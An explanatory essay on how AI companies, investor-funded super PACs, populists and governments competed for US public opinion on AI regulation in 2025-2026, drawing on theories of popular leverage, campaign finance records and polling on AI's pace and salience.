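# How AI Companies and Governments Compete for Public Opinion, and What It Suggests about Popular Leverage

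## Why would powerful rivals want public support if they no longer needed workers?

In 2025 and 2026, several powerful groups in the United States competed for public support on artificial intelligence (AI). They include the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as investors, AI safety campaigners, the federal government and the states. They disagree about how strictly the law should bind AI developers and who should write it, and they have spent heavily on advertising and elections.

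People with wealth, office or control of technology may give ordinary people things because they need something in return. Popular leverage is the ability of ordinary people to use that need to obtain something from the powerful. Today the powerful mainly need people's work. Under full automation, a hypothetical economy in which machines do all or nearly all work, owners and rulers would need neither human workers nor human soldiers. Some writers expect ordinary people to lose their influence at that point. Others reply that the powerful would still be fighting one another and would want allies.

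### The power to refuse

Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, gives a good account of why refusal works in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). He begins by observing that rulers have no power of their own. A president cannot personally collect taxes, run the railways and guard the prisons. Rulers draw on six things: authority (people's belief that the ruler has a right to command), the number of people who obey and help, their skills, habits of obedience, material resources, and the means of punishment. All six depend, directly or indirectly, on the cooperation of the governed.

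A strike interrupts the supply of labor, and if enough workers join, the economy stops. The ruler can respond with force, but that takes police and soldiers, who can also refuse. A ruler who faces enough refusal for long enough has to make concessions or lose power. This works only if people refuse together. Sharp notes that rulers can deal with their subjects one at a time when the ruling minority is united and the majority has no organizations of its own.

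According to Sharp, how much an act of refusal achieves depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions join them, and how far the ruler depends on them. If full automation ended the ruler's need for workers, even a strike by the whole population would stop nothing. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and automation passes it. People without wages pay little tax and buy little, so tax strikes and boycotts would weaken too. Machines that could guard and fight would also replace soldiers who might refuse to fire.

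Versions of this worry are now common. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies it to states, and von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) applies it to the conditions that once led elites to extend the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the competing companies, shares this worry. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole.

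### The reply from rivalry

All of this treats the powerful as a single body, and they plainly aren't one. They form elite factions, groups with wealth, office or control of technology that compete with other such groups. The argument from rivalry runs like this:

1. Under full automation, no faction needs ordinary people's work.
2. Several factions still exist, and each has reason to fear that another will come out on top.
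3. Public support helps a faction defeat or restrain its rivals.
4. So the factions compete for public support.
5. To win that support and keep it, they have to give the public something of value.

If all five hold, ordinary people keep some influence even though nobody needs their work.

*Automation and political power*, an exchange on the web forum LessWrong, contains an informal version of part of this argument. One participant expects parties, firms, governments and rival states all to seek power and to have reasons to stop the others from concentrating it. But this participant claims only that the public keeps its bargaining power during a "hybrid" period, in which AI still has to work alongside people, which is less than the full argument requires. Whether that will be enough, the participant says, "remains to be seen". The other participant would rather rebuild the strike by technical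 means, with automated machinery that runs only while some large share of the population, perhaps 75%, leaves its cryptographic permission switched on.

Much depends on the factions staying divided. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model a state that acts for all owners of capital. Workers may revolt, and a revolt is more likely to succeed when capital earns more relative to labor. The state can reduce this danger through redistribution, by taxing income to fund public goods that workers would lose in a revolt, or it can pay for repression. Automation keeps widening the gap between what capital and labor earn, so redistribution keeps getting more expensive, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As capital accumulates, the state ends up choosing repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

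Real owners do not act as one, as Acemoglu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Without a state to restrain firms, each one automates more than owners as a group would like, because it ignores the risk of revolt that it adds for the others. This kind of disunity does not help workers, since it speeds up automation and makes revolt more likely without leading any firm to offer them anything. The rivalry argument therefore requires elites to compete over something the public can help decide. One would look for such competition in lobbying and campaign contributions, which Acemoglu and colleagues leave to later work.

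### Drawing in the crowd

The classic account of why rivals turn to the public is in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who gave an earlier version in a 1957 lecture, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*. Suppose Tom and Dick are fighting and Harry steps in. This changes the fight, whatever Harry does. Each further person who joins changes it again, and the newcomers are unlikely to divide evenly between the two sides. So whoever is losing has a reason to bring more people in, and whoever is winning has a reason to keep them out.

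Schattschneider argued that in politics, the losers of a private conflict appeal to public authority for relief, while the likely winners try to keep the conflict private. He thought the likely winners succeed in a very large share of all conflicts. His book makes the same point using a street fight, in which "the audience determines the outcome of the fight", as quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider: The Semisovereign People*, a set of old graduate-student notes.

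This fits the rivalry argument, since nothing in the story requires Harry to be anyone's employee. Schattschneider also thought competition was essential, writing that "the people are powerless if the political enterprise is not competitive" (quoted in Wikisum). But he thought the public could settle a quarrel between private interests only if a government was strong enough to step in and enforce the result, a condition that matters more as automation advances. Harry matters because he can pull Dick off Tom, and he would matter much less if he could only watch and cheer. Anyone making the rivalry argument therefore has to explain how, under full automation, the public's preference would lead to a loss for the faction it dislikes. Elections might do this if the losers still obeyed the results.

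Schattschneider also thought that the public usually didn't choose what the fight was about. In his view, competing leaders define the alternatives and the public picks among them. He called the power to define the alternatives the supreme instrument of power.

Ken Kollman, another political scientist, asked why interest groups appeal to the public when they can lobby officials directly. For *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers about issues ranging from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor. Kollman's answer is that public campaigns show politicians an issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people when they vote or act. Politicians usually have a fair idea of which side is popular, but they are much less sure what people care about enough to punish them for. A flood of letters from a legislator's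 own district is evidence of salience that a poll doesn't provide, because it is hard to produce on a subject that bores everyone there.

A campaign should therefore help a group most when the public already agrees with it, and Kollman mostly found this, with some important exceptions. Kollman's earlier dissertation, also called *Outside Lobbying*, compared the positions of more than sixty groups with opinion data. Groups in line with public opinion appealed to the public more extensively than other groups did.

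The formal model assumes that an issue's salience is set before any lobbying starts, and this is its weak point. The political scientist Gary McKissick points out in a review, and Kollman acknowledges, that lobbying can itself make people care about an issue, and that may be its whole purpose. This is a large exception for a new technology that most people have only begun to think about.

Schattschneider expects the losing side to go public and Kollman expects the popular side to, and the two views are largely compatible. The faction with the most to gain from a public appeal is losing in private but would have the public's support if people were paying attention. A faction with influence over officials and an unpopular position should stay quiet. If it spends heavily on the public anyway, it probably fears that the issue will soon attract attention. A later model, in Stephane Wolton's *Lobbying,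 Inside and Out*, predicts that private lobbying goes with compromises, which reflect the influence of the group defending existing policy, while public campaigning goes with sweeping reforms, which reflect the strength of the group seeking change.

### A weapon is not yet leverage

Schattschneider and Kollman explain why elites would find the public useful, but the public can be useful to elites without getting anything in return. The rivalry argument is easiest to overstate on this point.

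Public opinion is a weapon when one powerful group uses public support to defeat or constrain another, whether or not the public gains. For example, one AI company might convince voters that another is reckless, and legislators might respond with a rule that the accuser already meets and the accused cannot afford to follow. Public opinion would have decided the outcome, but the winner would owe the public nothing, whether people may be safer or may just have one less company to buy from. The public has leverage only if a faction had to grant people something it would otherwise have kept, because they could have withheld their support or given it to a rival.

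So rivals that compete for public support need not pay for it if they can get it more cheaply, most obviously through persuasion. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need public backing to carry out policy and can shift what the public wants, at a cost. A single elite pulls society toward maximum polarization because a closely divided public is cheaper to swing the next time, and AI speeds this up by making persuasion cheaper. Competition between elites can reverse this pull, because an elite may foster cohesion to lock out future competitors. In both cases the elite changes what the public wants for its own benefit, instead of changing its conduct in response to the public, as it would if the public had leverage.

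Rivals can also seek public support with promises, which require less of them than concessions. By the summer of 2026, politicians of both parties and AI companies were offering Americans a share of the wealth from AI, according to Nathan Gardels in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the leading AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a 2.5% tax on large companies, also payable in shares. President Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public ownership. These offers look a lot like rivals bidding for support, but an offer becomes a concession only when a company or government actually gives up or grants something of value to win or keep that support.

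### Four signs to look for

The cases from the present contest can be checked for four things:

1. Rivals spend money or effort to win the public.
2. The outcome depends on how the public responds.
3. A rival retreats or makes a concession because of that response.
4. The public's gain lasts.

Spending is easy to observe, but it shows only that somebody thought public support was worth having. If the outcome also depends on the public's response, opinion has worked as a weapon. The public has leverage only when a faction backs down or concedes something and ordinary people gain from it. It also matters whether the gain lasts, because a faction can grant something before an election and take it back once the danger has passed.

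It is hard to tell whether a public campaign caused the victory that followed it. Kollman found that groups mostly go public when people already agree with them, so the popular side might have won without the campaign. Elites can also misread the public. *Contending in Front of an Audience*, an article on social movements and their opponents, argues that neither side can see its audience directly, so both rely on substitutes such as how many people each side mobilizes. A company may therefore retreat from a backlash that is smaller than it looks, or fail to respond to a real one that nobody has organized. Elites also sometimes concede early and quietly to avoid a fight they see coming. A search for public battles will miss these concessions, even though they reflect real popular leverage.

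Even a case that shows all four signs would be an imperfect test, because full automation has not arrived. Americans still work, vote, pay taxes and buy products, and AI companies still need employees and customers. When a company gives way to the public today, it may be worried about a rival with public support or about losing staff and sales. Usually it is worried about both, and outsiders can't tell how much each matters. Public success in winning concessions now would therefore be weak evidence that rivalry alone could protect people later. Failure would be stronger evidence that it could not, because if rivals who still need the public in all these ways can compete for its support without giving it much, it is hard to see why they would be more generous once they needed only its good opinion. However, the stakes are still modest for most voters, and the public might get more if it cared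 more.

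## Who is competing for the public over AI policy, and what does each side want?

Two networks of political committees supplied most of the money in this contest. They disagree about how strict AI law should be and whether federal rules should override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Leading the Future wants light regulation under one national law. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its nonprofit opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. Other competitors include populists in both parties, the White House, state governments and campaigners who stay out of elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts six factions and finds that only three spent substantial amounts on the 2026 elections.

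### Investors who want one national law

Leading the Future is the largest network that favors light regulation. Its core is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC raised $50.3 million in 2025, its first year, nearly all of it from four people. The Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026) lists gifts of $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each by the 2026 election, which brings the total from the three households to $75 million. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a running count of AI industry donations, puts the industry's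 total gifts to the super PAC at $75.1 million.

WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the network says it opposes policies that would stifle innovation, let China take the lead or keep AI's benefits from people. It also objects to different rules in every state. One of its early ads attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, and warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". NOTUS calls the network's preferred phrase, a "national regulatory framework", a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. In principle a national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, but the network wants light regulation, so it presumably isn't seeking a stricter law.

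The donors have a clear financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, which Brockman co-founded and helps run. Rules that delay AI products or make them more expensive would reduce what such investments earn.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has mostly stayed out of this network and funds its own committees. WYSU reports that these committees target AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google has joined Meta in backing another for California's legislative races. A tracking site, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists a Texas committee called Forge the Future, an Illinois committee called Making Our Tomorrow, and two more that held $45 million and $20 million unspent. Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million at the time of that count. Meta's interest in state policy makes sense, since the states were the ones writing AI rules.

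A smaller group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates. In Kansas, it paid for an ad that promoted AI and claimed that left-wing politicians, including Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wanted to regulate it to suit themselves (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The ad encouraged conservative voters to dislike regulation because of who was proposing it.

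### Public First and Anthropic

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, which had started a few months earlier. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), a US advocacy organization that may do some political work and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

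Anthropic (2026) explained its July donation by setting out the policies it wants. Developers of the most powerful models would have to test them for catastrophic risks, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and keep their systems secure. Governments would be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and ultimately slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips. It said the donation was partly meant to make the debate more salient. Kollman's work on lobbying would predict that a group would try to do this when it believes the public already agrees with it. Carson reasons similarly, saying that Public First needs less money than its rival because public opinion is on its side.

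The nonprofit, Public First Action, has other large donors besides Anthropic. It said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, and the nonprofit does not have to say who gave the other $60 million or so. The network's super PACs must name their donors, who include some Anthropic researchers and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

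The two companies' employees are less clearly divided between the camps. Gage lists Dream NYC, a group funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, among Public First's allies. Some OpenAI employees were therefore funding the side that OpenAI's president was spending money to defeat. Another ally, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back that spent $3.3 million to support Bores.

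### Populists in both parties

Anthropic's July list contains no measures on jobs, electricity bills or data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Leading the Future wants fewer obstacles to AI and the data centers behind it. That left room for a third group of spenders, the AI populists, who mainly object to who controls AI and try to make AI-industry money a liability for candidates.

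Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. Its money comes from AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage writes that these campaigners want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. They therefore have a partisan interest as well as a view about AI. All six candidates Tomorrow Together targeted were Republicans, as were four of the five Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election.

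Populist Republicans share much of this suspicion of large technology companies but had no super PAC of their own in the race. Gage finds them among the voters who turned against data centers and among the Republican candidates whom both Public First and the industry's committees courted. They matter more than their lack of money suggests, because a national law overriding the states is hard to pass if part of the president's party objects.

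### Governments and outside campaigners

President Trump wants Congress to preempt what he calls "cumbersome" state laws, as Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 federal actions, mostly for deregulation, infrastructure and winning markets abroad. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, notes that much of the plan repeats AI industry lobbyists' arguments. The president also has a more direct interest, since AI industry donors have given him $42 million in this election cycle, more than they gave any other politician, according to Citation Needed.

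The White House has an ally in Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that is backed by White House adviser David Sacks and can pressure members of Congress. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

State governments have led on AI regulation for the past three years, and preemption would take that authority away from them. Regulating AI can also raise a legislator's profile. Bores co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, and then campaigned for Congress on that record. But the states are not united. In Florida, where AI law is contested, Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor.

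Some campaigners try to reach the public without backing candidates. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their most powerful systems. In 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This would make public consent a condition of building the technology, a much stronger demand than either of the big networks makes. Gage also describes an "AI ethics" faction that influences policy but spends nothing on elections.

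### How the money reaches voters

An individual may give a candidate only $3,500 per election (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*), but a super PAC can accept donations of any size, so Brockman gave his millions to a super PAC instead of a campaign.

Both networks divide their money by party. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. Each received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First's equivalents are Jobs and Democracy, for Democratic races, and Defending Our Values, for Republican ones. This lets the same donors make opposite appeals. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found a Think Big ad in Utah praising a Democrat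 who "fought back against MAGA", and another ad funded by an AI super PAC in Texas praising Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

Most ads from AI super PACs do not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) connects this to polls in which most voters are skeptical of AI and do not want data centers nearby. Much of the spending was therefore not an attempt to win people over on AI. A voter who liked the Gober ad was expressing a view about Trump, and the donors got a friendly candidate without offering that voter anything on AI.

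Nonprofits give donors more privacy but less freedom to campaign. A 501(c)(4) can run ads that discuss a candidate's record on AI, and as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report its total income to the tax authorities each year. Supporting or opposing candidates can't be its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on this. Public First Action, for example, ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking people to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Leading the Future has its own nonprofit, Build American AI.

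Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports a further restriction on Anthropic's gifts. After the February gift, newspapers widely reported that Anthropic was funding election ads, and neither the company nor Public First Action corrected them. When Transformer later asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions, Anthropic replied that it had restricted the money from being used to influence federal elections. In July the company described a broader condition, that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

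The restriction is real, but its effect is easy to overstate. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' gifts on elections instead. Anthropic's gift may also raise the legal limit on the nonprofit's political spending. If politics has to stay under half of total spending, each extra dollar for education allows almost another dollar for politics. Transformer argues that for about two months, politicians who believed Anthropic was funding campaigns had reason to think they could safely support regulation. Public First therefore got some of the benefit of the money without spending it.

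Leading the Future's main donors are on public record, but most of the firms that make its ads are not. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, which reported that American Mission has paid $17.4 million since December 2025 to a new Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and that Think Big has paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments total $38.7 million.

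The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint about this in May with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. The group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the ads began, and that both appear to exist only on paper. The group suspects that they pass the money on to established firms that want to hide their work for the AI industry, or for both parties at once. The law requires committees to name such firms. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. When The Intercept reported in late October, the FEC had too few members to act on complaints, so no ruling was in prospect.

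### A plan borrowed from crypto

The AI networks borrowed this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which spent heavily on congressional races in 2024. AI donors set out to repeat what they saw as its success. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want regulation the industry dislikes, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

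The punishment is aimed mostly at other legislators. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". Any legislator considering crypto rules could conclude that they might be targeted next. If enough of them do, the industry gets its way in many offices for the price of one campaign and doesn't have to spend its whole fund.

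Rewarding candidates costs even less. Fairshake spreads fairly small sums over races that its candidates were always going to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It earns the gratitude of people who will be in Congress. It also gives Fairshake a high success rate, 91% in 2024 by its own account, which makes its threats more believable. But Fairshake has to carry out a threat in public now and then, and it can fail. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 despite $64 million of crypto money spent to stop him.

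Leading the Future's decision to target Bores fits the plan closely. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary, which he lost. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law over the next couple of years, and that the point was to send a message to other candidates.

A Fairshake-style fund does not fit the rivalry argument well. In that argument, factions compete for the public's support, but such a fund mostly seeks the cooperation of politicians. It punishes those who do not cooperate by running ads to turn voters against them, on whatever subject moves those voters. The public still affects the outcome, since the threat fails if voters ignore the ads, but any concessions go to the candidates.

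### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $70 million to more than $200 million, mostly because people counted different things.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, as given by Gage | $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by AI-focused super PACs, to November 6 |
| Tech Influence Watch, as given by Stan | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats |
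| Campaign Legal Center | over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and to groups that hide their donors |
| Citation Needed | over $207 million | All tracked gifts from the AI industry to 851 federal recipients |

The two lowest figures measure nearly the same thing. Transformer follows a chosen list of committees with known ties to the AI industry, according to its *About This Tracker*. Tech Influence Watch, a project of the writer Molly White, keeps a separate count. Differences in their lists and cutoff dates probably explain the gap. Counts vary even for a single race. Estimates of what Leading the Future's side spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

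The Campaign Legal Center's figure in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) is much higher because it counts everything donors gave, spent or not. In June, Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees and only about $54 million spent. Leading the Future finished the cycle with more than $20 million left, after Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million. The Campaign Legal Center's total also includes gifts to nonprofits, which may fund public education and lobbying and never appear as campaign spending.

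Citation Needed's count is the broadest. It includes Trump's $42 million, gifts to party committees, and $23.8 million that donors with AI interests gave to Fairshake, a crypto fund. It measures the industry's political giving well, but is a poor guide to the fight over AI policy. White's often-quoted $250 million combines spending by crypto and AI super PACs, and about $170 million of it was crypto's.

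Transformer's figure is the most useful measure of the contest over public support. Surprisingly, it shows that committees on the "pro-safety" side, which here includes the AI populists, outspent Leading the Future and its allies by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. In the spring, Transformer had said Public First might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". But the figure leaves out state races, nonprofit issue ads and lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025 alone, so private lobbying remained well funded while public campaigns got the attention.

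None of these sums is enormous by the standards of American politics. Elon Musk alone gave around $445 million in this election cycle, roughly six times what all the AI super PACs on Transformer's list spent combined.

### Whose interests do the rules serve?

Each camp accuses the other of presenting its business interests as public policy. Bores called Leading the Future's donors "a handful of oligarchs determined to prevent any check on their power". The charge is plausible, since the donors are among those who would gain most from lighter rules. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, answer that leadership in AI will define economic growth and national security, and that lawmakers must not let "demagoguery" make the country fall behind. This claim about the national interest could be right even though the donors would profit. But it does not show that light regulation is the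 only way to stay ahead of China, and Anthropic defends its own, stricter proposals partly on the same ground.

Leading the Future's side makes the opposite charge against Anthropic, arguing that regulation entrenches incumbents like it. A large developer can spread the cost of testing and outside evaluation over much more revenue than a newcomer can. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investment, and White said that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between them. The Campaign Legal Center considers Anthropic's donations part of the same influence operation as those of OpenAI's backers.

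When Anthropic announced its first gift, it said that AI companies have a responsibility to make sure the technology serves the public good, "not just their own interests". Such a statement is easy to make, so the company's proposals are better evidence of its motives. Some would hurt Anthropic's own business, above all the power to block a dangerous model, which would apply to its products too. Others would benefit it by holding back Chinese competitors, including tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains a model on the output of a rival's. The proposals look like those of a company that believes its own warnings and also considers which rules it can accept.

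## What does the public think about AI, and how much does it care?

Polls from 2026 support Brad Carson's view that the public already agrees with Public First, at least on direction (which side people take). Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and want the government to keep it under control. But a politician deciding whether to defy an AI company also needs to know the issue's salience (how much people care about it), and poll results on salience range from 1% to 56%.

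### Most Americans think AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Of those, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

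Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In January, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

The two surveys differed more in their other answers than in these totals. In Pew's survey, 16% said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's picked one of the three answers about speed. The share who thought the pace was right or too slow was 21% in Pew's survey and about 35% in AP-NORC's. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the surveys, but some of the difference probably comes from people with no firm view, who will say they're unsure if a pollster makes that easy.

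Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much the wording matters. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In a recent Pew survey, 52% were "more concerned than excited", 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the negative share is similar in both polls, while the positive share is more than four times as large in the second. Many people in Pew's middle group may be mild optimists. Campaigners overstate their case when they treat the 9% as everyone who likes AI.

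The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Public opinion of AI has been getting worse as more people use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults use chatbots daily, and that more adults expect AI to harm them than to help them. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a September survey by Navigator Research in which AI's favorability had dropped sharply since December, yet a majority said they used AI at least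 once a day. Customers could in principle punish AI companies by leaving, but so far they are signing up even as they complain, so the companies have little commercial reason to make concessions.

### Parties and countries

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but both mostly lean the same way. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

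*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults overall called human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This is awkward for Leading the Future and the White House, which both cite competition with China to argue for light rules.

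The parties differ more in how strongly they feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The parties may also differ on what should be done about AI. In a CNBC poll of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% said companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and 27% preferred a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Transformer's late-2026 poll for its series on the next presidential election found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A candidate in a Republican primary would be unwise to rely on that result, because voters can think AI is moving too fast without wanting development to stop.

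Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. The rivalry argument depends on people like that 39%, whose support can still be won by whoever makes the best offer. But they may not believe any offer that depends on the government. In a January Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, nearly the same share as in 2023.

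People in many Asian countries are generally more positive about AI than people in the United States and other English-speaking countries. An AI company in much of Asia might therefore gain by drawing attention to AI, while an American company gains by avoiding that attention. The American contest shows how rivals compete when the public is wary, and a friendlier public might ask for less.

### How AI can matter to 56% of voters and to 1%

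Two figures on how much AI influenced voters in the November midterms seem impossible to reconcile. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

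Both sets of voters could have been answering sincerely. Suppose a voter rates the importance of the cost of living at nine out of ten, government corruption at eight and AI at six. This voter might tell a pollster that AI was a major factor in their vote, but name the cost of living when asked for the one thing that drove it. If every voter were like this, 100% would call AI a major factor and none would name it as the main one.

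NBC used the first kind of question, which lets people rate each issue separately, so they can call everything important. In the same exit poll, 90% of voters rated government corruption as crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI and data centers had the lowest score of the five, at 56%. On average, voters gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues.

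Asking people to rate an issue's influence on their vote can also overstate that influence. The firm TrueDot tested this in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only the 33% who said yes were then asked how much. The 24-point difference came from giving people an easy chance to say no. OpenAI has an interest in low numbers, but its funding is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two groups were chosen at random.

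Forced-choice questions have the opposite fault. They record only each person's top issue, so an issue that comes second for every voter looks the same as one that nobody has heard of. They also undercount any issue that people experience through another one. An NBC poll in October found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, and some commentators took this as proof that the backlash was imaginary. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues in response that voters' main objection to data centers is that they may raise electricity prices, and that more voters in the same poll chose the cost of living than any other issue. Some of those voters could plausibly have had data centers in mind, but nobody knows how many, and prices would have angered voters even without data centers.

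The surveys look much less contradictory when they are in order of how much they make people choose:

| What people said about AI or data centers | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A crucial or major factor in their vote | NBC exit poll, as given by Lundry | 56% |
| A crucial factor in their vote | NBC exit poll, as given by Lundry | 23% |
| A policy priority | Navigator Research, as given by Boudreau | 16% |
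| One of their top two issues | The Argument, as given by Jain | 6% |
| The most important issue facing the country | NBC October poll, as given by Reason | 3% |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, as given by Mills | 1% |

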